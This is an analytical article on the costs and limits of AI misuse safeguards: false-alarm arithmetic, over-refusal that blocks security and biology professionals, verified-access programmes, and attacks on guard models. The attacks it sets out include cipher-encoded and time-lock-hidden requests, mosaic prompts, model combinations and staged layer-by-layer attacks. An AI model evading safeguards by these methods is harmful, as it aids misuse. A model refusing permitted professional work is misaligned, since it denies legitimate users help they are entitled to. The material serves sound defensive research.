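Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 90 of those and has a false positive rate of 0.05%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system flagged. The harmless conversations then produce about 5,000 false alarms, so only 90 of 5,090 flags, or 1.8%, are right. In general,

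$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where π is the share of conversations that are dangerous, *r* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the false positive rate. Catching all 100 dangerous conversations would raise the result only to 2%. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 55 times lower.

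If the system automatically blocks every flagged conversation, it wrongly interrupts about one conversation in 2,000. Most users could tolerate this if they can rephrase the request or get an answer from a weaker model. But if every flag closed an account, about 55 innocent customers would lose their accounts for each dangerous customer who did.

Human review is also expensive at this rate. At five minutes per flag, 5,090 flags would occupy 53 people for an eight-hour day. They would read about 57 conversations for each dangerous one they found, and would not see the ten dangerous ones the classifier missed.

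A second check on flagged conversations greatly reduces the reviewers' work. If it forwards 90% of the dangerous conversations and 2% of the false alarms, reviewers receive 81 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones, which take about 15 hours to read. However, it also misses nine attacks that the first classifier caught. The provider can also consider which accounts the flags come from. In a group of suspicious accounts where one conversation in 100 is dangerous, the original classifier's flags would be right 95% of the time.

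### Training, computation, delay and staff

The main burden of adversarial training is the extra computation before launch, though it sometimes also lowers the model's accuracy. Developers have to repeat it for every new model, but it adds no computation to each request, whereas guard models and ensembles do.

The size of a guard model gives a rough estimate of the computation it adds, since a language model does about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A guard model with 8 billion weights that processes all the input and output of a 70-billion-weight primary model would add about 11%. A guard model that generates written reasoning before classifying the text adds more, because it has to process those extra tokens too. Running the primary model on ten altered copies of a prompt instead of the original adds 900%. What the provider pays also depends on the hardware and on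 how many requests it can process together.

The delay a safeguard adds doesn't depend only on how much computation it needs. A prompt check that finishes before the primary model starts adds its whole running time to the wait for the first token. If the two run at the same time and the system withholds the answer until the check finishes, the user waits longer only when the check takes longer than the model. Ten copies of a model running at once take only as long as the slowest copy, but they need ten times the capacity. Alfano and colleagues' activation probe needed very little computation, yet it noticeably delayed the first token when it shared chips with the primary model.

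Safeguards also take up staff time. In the month before it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### Over-refusal in tests and in service

Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, like a question about how to kill a computer process. Anthropic uses its own set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of these prompts through the programming interface and 0.59% on Claude.ai, where standing instructions make the model more careful. Fable 5.1 refused none through the programming interface and 0.34% on Claude.ai. The highest rate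 among the models compared was 1.54%, for Claude Sonnet 5 on Claude.ai.

Users of Fable 5 reported more over-refusal than these figures suggest. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, described customers' complaints about refusals of harmless questions the day after the launch. An independent tester, seconds0, put 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and its classifier blocked 43 of them (36%). That was a small test of one early configuration, and the rate depends on which subjects the questions cover.

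The two sets of results are compatible because Anthropic ran its benchmark without the production classifiers. The model rarely refused harmless prompts, but the classifiers blocked many of them. An over-refusal score for the primary model alone is therefore weak evidence of how often the whole system blocks harmless prompts.

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards as a whole triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on false alarms. On a service with 10 million sessions a day, 5% would be 500,000 interrupted sessions. That is 100 times the number of false alarms in the example above, although one session can contain many requests.

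### How much ability users lose

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, an older Claude Opus model usually answers instead, so a user whose harmless request is flagged still gets help, but weaker help. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the loss.

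The same article reports that the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. It is more likely that the test counted blocked questions as wrong answers than that a weaker substitute model caused so large a fall, since even the much older Claude Opus 4 scored well above 55.56% in Cunningham and colleagues' tests.

A cleaner comparison uses one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser restrictions for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos. The stricter safeguards lowered the score by about five points, even though Opus 4.8 completed the flagged cybersecurity tasks. The loss was much greater on Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, where the classifiers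 fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed only about as well as Opus 4.8.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Many of these false alarms are deliberate. A classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, so a threshold placed exactly on that boundary would let some harmful requests through. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the "safety margin".

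The margin also helps protect against weak jailbreaks. A jailbreak that makes requests look slightly safer might get a routine security check past the classifier, but a request to build a working attack would still fall well inside the blocked region. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier launch.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk "dual-use" work that serves both attackers and defenders, such as penetration testing (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses). They should allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth category is low-risk dual-use work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow most of this work, but it blocks a large fraction as part of its safety margin.

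An incident in June 2026 showed how disruptive a case at the edge of the safety margin can be. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. After learning of this, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

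Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. By that account, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique. It works more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more of users' harmless coding and debugging.

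Anthropic has since reduced the interruptions. The safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, make about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session than the previous safeguards did. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that lets the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic says it chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. If Anthropic keeps widening the margin for stronger models, classifiers will have to become more accurate with each one to keep false alarms from rising.

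### The professions that bear the false alarms

False alarms fall unevenly across users, and an average over all users doesn't show this. If all 5,000 false alarms in the earlier example fell on 50,000 conversations with security staff and biologists, those users would face a 10% false positive rate while the service reported 0.05%.

InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, relays complaints that security researchers made to TechCrunch or posted online. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM wrote that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it touched on security. Matt Suiche of the startup Tolmo found that a request for secure code was treated as cybersecurity work and the user was switched to an older model. But he thought it reasonable to start with strict rules and loosen them later.

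The restrictions on biology were broader still. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It gives two examples of why dangerous and legitimate biology are hard to separate: making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. This mainly helped people asking about health or studying biology. Fable 5 still hands requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

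Published false positive rates leave out much of the legitimate work that safeguards block. When Fable 5 refuses an authorised penetration tester or a vaccine researcher, the classifier is often working as intended, so the developer doesn't count the refusal as an error, even though the professional loses the help.

A narrower restriction covers some work on building frontier AI models. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, complained that the restriction would hamper people who apply AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease (Fortune, 2026).

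According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company charges users for requests that its biology classifier stops before any answer appears, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at that point, and says that false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it does charge. The checks also cover files, search results and connected accounts, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block.

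*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the model's original system card, defends the classifiers by arguing that without them the public would have had Opus all the time, not Mythos. This is a good answer to anyone who wanted an unrestricted release, but Anthropic could also have waited for better classifiers. The company estimates that waiting for better biology classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The early release was probably better than waiting for most users, but biologists got little from it.

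### Access for verified professionals

A request alone doesn't show whether a penetration tester has permission to attack a system, so developers check who the user is and loosen the safeguards for people they approve. Approved users should include fewer attackers, so an even larger share of the classifier's flags on their requests would be wrong, and a looser threshold makes sense.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and is the only tier open to individuals. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and exploit development for up to 75 people in an organisation. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. No tier allows extortion or physical damage, and approved users may still have some legitimate requests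 blocked. A separate programme gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos models.

Applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also attest that they have security controls such as multi-factor login, presumably because a stolen account would give an attacker access with looser safeguards. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews.

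In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes how safeguards interrupted work on a security flaw that Claude Code had found in the engineer's own product. The engineer objected to waiting days for approval, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data storage. The engineer instead used an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, to confirm and fix the flaw. The post argues that criminals can also use such models without asking anyone.

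The complaint about storage is too broad, because organisations already exempt from storage for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic requires storage for other participants so that it can monitor for misuse. The argument about criminals is stronger, because where an open-weight model can do the job, a block on Claude delays the defender but barely affects the attacker.

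OpenAI's scheme also began by checking the identity of individuals and letting companies request access for whole teams. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that its safeguards may affect legitimate security work while the company adjusts its classifiers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company aims for very few users to need to join. According to OpenAI, the programme has since become Daybreak Access, with tiers called Blue and Red. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, but the programme admits only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, which excludes independent biologists.

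### Measured costs compared

The figures below come from different tests, so they show the kind of drawback each safeguard has but can't be used to rank the safeguards. A dash means the tests gave no figure. Delay has the fewest measurements.

| Safeguard | Compute | Delay | False alarms | Lost ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, image classifiers | Bartoldson and colleagues: 9 times as much per training iteration with a ten-step attack | None added | — | Bunzel: 7.9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over many networks |
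| Adversarial training, R2D2 | 128 chip-hours of training | None added | — | MT-Bench score down from 6.5 to 6.0 |
| SmoothLLM with 20 copies | 20 model runs per prompt | — | — | PIQA accuracy down from 76.7% to 70.3% |
| Seven safeguards around Vicuna | — | — | Refusals of borderline harmless prompts up from 8% to 83% | — |
| Qwen3Guard | — | — | 4% of harmless texts in loose mode, 15% in strict mode | — |
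| Anthropic's text classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% more | — | 0.38 points more traffic refused | — |
| Anthropic's probe and exchange classifier | About 1% more | — | 0.05% of traffic flagged | — |
| Reflection AI's probe on shared chips | 4.8% less text per second | First token after 385 ms, up from 288 ms | 0.56% of harmless coding sessions | — |
| Claude Code's auto mode | — | — | 0.4% of ordinary actions | — |
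| Fable 5 safeguards at launch | — | — | Under 5% of sessions, including correct blocks | — |
| Fable 5.1 safeguards | — | — | — | Terminal-Bench 4.0 score of 55.8%, against 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 |

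## Limits of screening with a secondary model

Attacks can still get through even if a developer accepts all of these drawbacks. Better training would prevent some of these failures, but others happen because the secondary model lacks information or computing time, or never receives the traffic.

### Attacks on the screen itself

A secondary model is a learned classifier, so an attacker can search for inputs it misclassifies. Researchers did this with early detectors of adversarial images, and again with the guard models among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

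Older guard models also miss many attacks that were not designed to evade them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues tested two of these models on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Llama Guard 2 let 34% of the prompts through, and the smallest ShieldGemma model let 79% through. Each guard model then checked answers from three primary models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Between 20% and 23% of the jailbreaks got past both of Llama Guard's checks, and between 66% and 71% got past both of ShieldGemma's. The true failure rates may be lower, because the test counted every answer that passed as a failure, even if it was harmless.

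Stronger guard models make an attacker work much harder. Red-teamers attacking Anthropic's first cascade needed an average of 33 hours to find a high-risk vulnerability, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The developer can then retrain the guard model on the new attack without changing the primary model, and the attacker has to look for another vulnerability.

### What no filter can decide

More training doesn't help if the filter lacks the information or computing time to judge a request. Two groups have proved theorems about this. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic filters, which look for fixed patterns such as forbidden words, from semantic filters, which judge what a text means. Guard models are semantic filters.

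One of their results applies Rice's theorem to requests that contain programs. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour belongs to a permitted class (unless the class includes all behaviour or none). For any program A that only does calculations, one can write a new program that runs A to the end and then deletes the user's files. The new program does harm only if A eventually stops. A filter that always classified such programs correctly could therefore determine whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

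Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. The theorem also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A cautious filter could refuse every program it can't verify, but it would then refuse many harmless ones.

Their other theorem does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can write its answer in any reversible code the user asks for. It also assumes that a filter should block an encoded text if it would block the original and the user can decode it. Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. Someone could pair a forbidden text with a permitted one, such as a weather report, and use the pairing as a code. A filter that receives only the weather report can't tell whether the user has that code, so it has to block the report. The same argument applies to every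 other permitted text. If *P* is the set of permitted texts and Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length *n*, then

$$P = \varnothing \quad\text{or}\quad P = \Sigma^n$$

so the filter must block everything or nothing.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds. A code that turned a one-line weather report into a page of instructions would already have to contain most of those instructions, so attackers need a general-purpose code such as encryption, and its output usually looks like gibberish. The theorem also covers only filters that read the answer alone. Glukhov and colleagues point out that it does not apply to a filter that also reads the prompt, as an exchange classifier does, and they did not study methods that read the model's internal representations.

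### Prompts hidden in time-lock puzzles

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied what happens when a filter has much less computing time than the model it protects. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solution is

$$f(n,r) = r^{\,2^t} \bmod n$$

where *n* is the product of two large primes, *r* is a random number and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone can find the solution by squaring *r*, squaring the result and so on, *t* times. Cryptographers assume that without the primes nobody can skip these steps or divide them among several computers.

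The puzzle's maker knows the primes *p* and *q*, and can replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With *p* = 5, *q* = 7, *r* = 2 and *t* = 5, the exponent is 32, which leaves a remainder of 8 after division by 24. The solution is 2⁸ = 256, which leaves a remainder of 11 after division by 35. Squaring 2 five times, and taking the remainder after division by 35 each time, gives 4, 16, 11, 16 and 11, so the two methods agree. The shortcut saves little here, but if *t* were a billion, the maker would need a few thousand multiplications instead of the billion that everyone else would need.

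An attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to a puzzle, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a prompt that looks harmless. Language models choose their words partly at random, so those choices can carry data. If a program that writes harmless prompts is equally likely to ask for a poem about the sea or the sky, "sea" can stand for 0 and "sky" for 1. Because the hidden data look random, a filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the finished prompt from a harmless one. The primary model recovers the data from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

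Ball and colleagues prove that, for any source of harmless prompts, there is a language model for which such an attack works against every filter that runs significantly faster than the model. The proof assumes that the puzzle is secure, that harmless prompts vary enough to carry the hidden data, and that the filter can't inspect the model's weights during use. The assumption about speed is realistic, since guard models are usually much smaller than the models they protect.

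A second theorem covers filters that check answers, including filters that use more computation than the model. In this theorem, the harm depends on a puzzle that neither the model nor the filter has time to solve. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients, a harm that is difficult to recognise in advance. The theorem is more relevant to a model that can't be trusted than to a user who wants a weapon recipe, because that user has to be able to read the answer.

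### From the theorems to real models

Ball and colleagues prove that for every fast filter there is some model it can't protect. They constructed that model to search its prompts for hidden puzzles, and they concede in their 2025 paper that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem doesn't show that a particular filter fails on Claude or Gemini, so the Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the results.

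In their 2026 paper, Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body imposing a filter may not know how a model works inside, so the filter has to work for every model, and one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on filters alone, but a weaker one against a developer doing so, because the developer trained the primary model and can test the filter on it.

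Real models do decode disguised requests, however. In an experiment described by Quanta Magazine, Fairoze and colleagues encoded harmful requests with a simple cipher. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok missed the requests, but the models decoded and answered them. Ball and colleagues tried five simple encodings on their collection of jailbreaks. The encodings raised the share that got past Llama Guard 2 from 34% to between 66% and 88%, but made less difference to ShieldGemma, which already let most of the unencoded jailbreaks through.

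The attacks that worked on real models used visible codes, while the attack that no fast filter can detect requires a model designed to work with it. A developer could therefore stop many real attacks by blocking text that the guard model can't read. But this would cause false alarms, because programmers often paste encoded data into their prompts for ordinary reasons.

A developer could also use a guard model as large as the primary model. Ball and colleagues object that it would be just as hard to align, and that a developer who trusted it could use it in place of the primary model. Cascades reduce the compute needed to run a large guard model, but that model still never receives what the lightweight first stage fails to flag.

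The theorem also doesn't rule out detecting a hidden request with activation probes or Claude's self-assessment, because both use the primary model's own computations. But they may still miss the request, and researchers have already fooled probes by manipulating activations.

### Answers lost to the disguise

Disguising a request also tends to make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4, which scored 74% on hard science questions without them. Its accuracy fell to 32% with one disguise and 49% with the other, so it kept about a seventh of its advantage over guessing in the first case and about half in the second.

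The loss of accuracy compounds when a project requires several correct answers. If five steps were independent and each as hard as these questions, the model would get all five right 22% of the time without a disguise, 2.8% under the milder disguise and 0.4% under the other. A novice who can't recognise a wrong answer might not find out which step failed.

This protection is probably weaker for newer models, which can follow more complicated instructions than Claude Opus 4. It also matters less when the attacker can check the answer, for instance by running code and asking again if it fails.

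### Harm assembled from harmless pieces

Attackers can avoid disguising a harmful request by splitting it into requests that are harmless on their own, which Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for unlocking them, but many of its parts also appear in ordinary software. If a user asks for each part in a separate conversation, a guard model that judges one conversation at a time has no good basis for blocking any of the requests.

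Even if a filter permits only two answers, a user could have the model use them as 0 and 1 to extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 requests. Account monitoring should detect that volume, and a filter on prompts might block the instructions that set up the encoding.

An attacker using mosaic prompts must also know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. Experts are therefore likely to benefit more than novices, though Glukhov and colleagues note that a user may be able to learn the overall structure from the model too.

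The pieces can also come from different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with 300 requests for code containing a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, wrote a secure version of the program, and a weaker open-weight model then added the flaw. The weaker model was also tested alone in two ways, and the table compares the combination with the better of those two results.

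| Weaker model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused. The weaker models rarely refused but often couldn't write a working program. The benefit of combining Claude 3 Opus with a weaker model ranged from 4 percentage points for Llama 2 13B to 39 for Llama 2 70B.

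A perfect guard model would not have stopped this, because Claude received an ordinary programming question and gave a secure answer. Jones and colleagues also tested an automated version for harder tasks, in which the weaker model generates related harmless questions for the stronger one and uses the answers as examples.

A provider can link suspicious conversations within one account, but it can't monitor what the user does with another company's model. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend testing each model in combination with others, and repeating the tests after release, because a new model from another developer can create new risks. These tests can inform a decision about whether to release a model, but they don't enable the guard model to recognise that a harmless request is part of an attack.

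### Requests with no correct label

Some requests are harmful from one person and legitimate from another. Let *q*(*x*) be the share of people sending request *x* who intend harm. If a classifier receives only the text, its error rate can't be lower than

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\min\big(q(x),\,1-q(x)\big)\big]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over all requests. Suppose that 5% of the people who ask for help with a certain piece of malware are attackers. A classifier that allows the request is wrong about that 5%, and one that blocks it is wrong about the other 95%. A larger model or more training examples can't improve on this, because the missing information isn't in the text.

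Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, describes one such case. Someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, and the company included it in a report on misuse. Scientists routinely apply for grants, and the text of an application may not show whether the work would be properly supervised. Given how much harm such a virus could do, blocking the request was probably right even if the applicant was honest.

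A refusal can also help an attacker by delaying the victim. During a breach at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which slowed the response, according to *the story behind the intelligence* by the security research group Talos. Talos adds that attackers meanwhile use models without such restrictions.

Access programmes for verified professionals supply some of the missing information. They help less in an emergency if the defender hasn't already joined one, and a verified user could still misuse the access.

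### Staged attacks on several layers

Several layers of screening provide less protection if they share a weakness or if an attacker can defeat them one at a time. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeats the layers one at a time. It succeeded on 71% of a set of severely harmful requests, while an ordinary automated attack on the same defences succeeded on none. The defences used the same guard model to check both prompts and answers.

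The researchers, most of them from FAR.AI, assumed that the attacker could tell whether the prompt check, the primary model or the output check had blocked each attempt. They say that Claude Opus 4's API revealed this at the time. Developers should therefore make every refusal look the same, so that an attacker doesn't know which part of the attack to improve. They may also need to hide differences in how long refusals take, since a prompt check can refuse before the primary model has written anything.

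Developers should also be careful about offering the same guard model as a separate service. Some companies have a moderation interface that anyone can query. If it uses the same model as the deployed system, attackers can practise on that layer without getting past the others.

Secrecy makes such attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. McKenzie and colleagues also developed a version of the attack entirely on substitute models, and it succeeded 33% of the time against the real defences. The defences in these tests refused about 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could accept, so a service set to refuse fewer might have stopped fewer attacks. But the models were small, with 14 billion weights in the primary model, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial systems.

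In these tests, McKenzie and colleagues had the output check read only the answer, so that text that had fooled the prompt check wouldn't also reach the output check directly. Anthropic's exchange classifiers also read the prompt, which helps them recognise coded answers but exposes them to the attacker's words. A developer could run both kinds of check, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, so that an attacker would have to fool both at once.

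Screening layers still help even when an attacker can get through them. McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack on the guarded system was less effective than the ordinary attack on the primary model alone, so having to get past the checks seems to have weakened it.

### Traffic that bypasses the screen

Even a very accurate guard model protects only the traffic it receives. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers came to be off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, which the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 contractors, who talk to the models and give feedback, had unscreened access from May 2025 to April 2026.

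The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. The lack of blocking was harder to notice because reviewers received no flags. Anthropic relied on outside companies to vet the contractors, and acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of them.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent during this period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, leaving 62 others. Serious misuse therefore appears to have been rare, but this check also relied on a secondary model, and the count excludes any high-risk conversations that Claude Sonnet 5 missed.

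In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document, Mowshowitz (2026) worries most that there are likely similar gaps not yet discovered. The commentary also mentions contractors who obtained an access key for Claude Mythos Preview and could use the model without restrictions. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, Mowshowitz would think it quite possible that the person had bypassed them rather than found a jailbreak.

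An average over all traffic would hide the danger of gaps in screening. If 1% of conversations were unscreened and attacks were spread evenly across conversations, only 1% of attacks would go unscreened. But an attacker who knew about the gap would use it every time, and the classifier's accuracy on screened conversations would make no difference to those attacks.

Companies also remove safeguards on purpose, for example to find out what a model can do without them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of best practices, after incidents in outside test environments. It has also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker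 protection. These steps leave fewer gaps, but a company still needs a complete list of the ways people can reach a model. It could test each route by regularly sending a harmless message that should set off an alarm.

Developers can't enforce screening on open-weight models, because a guard model is a separate program and anyone who downloads the primary model can run it without one. The developer receives no record of the conversations, can't close the user's account and can't withdraw downloaded copies. Refusal training remains in the weights, but a user can remove it by further training, as Jones and colleagues note.

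A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still screen their traffic. This screening protects only that company's service, so anyone with enough hardware can avoid it by running the model themselves.

### Judge models with the same blind spots

The language model that judges whether an attack succeeded can make the same mistakes as the guard model, which makes a weak defence look strong. Suppose a guard model lets through 100 of 1,000 harmful answers, a true attack success rate of 10%, and the judge also misses 10% of harmful answers. The reported rate depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

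| Overlap between the guard's and the judge's misses | Successful attacks the judge recognises | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90 of 100 | 9% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 45 of 100 | 4.5% |
| Identical | 0 of 100 | 0% |

The judge is right on 90% of ordinary examples in every row, so checking it on those examples wouldn't reveal the problem. The researcher has to check it on answers that the guard model let through.

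An attack can also affect the judge directly. The answers that McKenzie and colleagues collected sometimes contained text designed to fool the output check. They removed this text before passing the answers to the judge, because it might have fooled the judge too and led it to count successful attacks as failures.

McKenzie and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the answer the maximum harm score, to exclude superficial compliance.

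Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether each of 12,000 programs worked and contained the intended flaw, because having security experts label them all would have been too expensive. They didn't test GPT-4 itself, because language models tend to favour their own output. They argue that the increase from about 3% to 43% is too large for the judge's errors to explain, especially since nobody had optimised the programs to fool GPT-4. This argument is reasonable for such a large difference, but it wouldn't justify ranking two defences a few percentage points apart.

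Researchers can have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, including answers it marked as harmless. Where possible, they can also replace the judge with a test run by ordinary code. Code can check whether an agent sent a forbidden email, for instance, but not whether instructions for making a pathogen would work, and trying them out would be dangerous.
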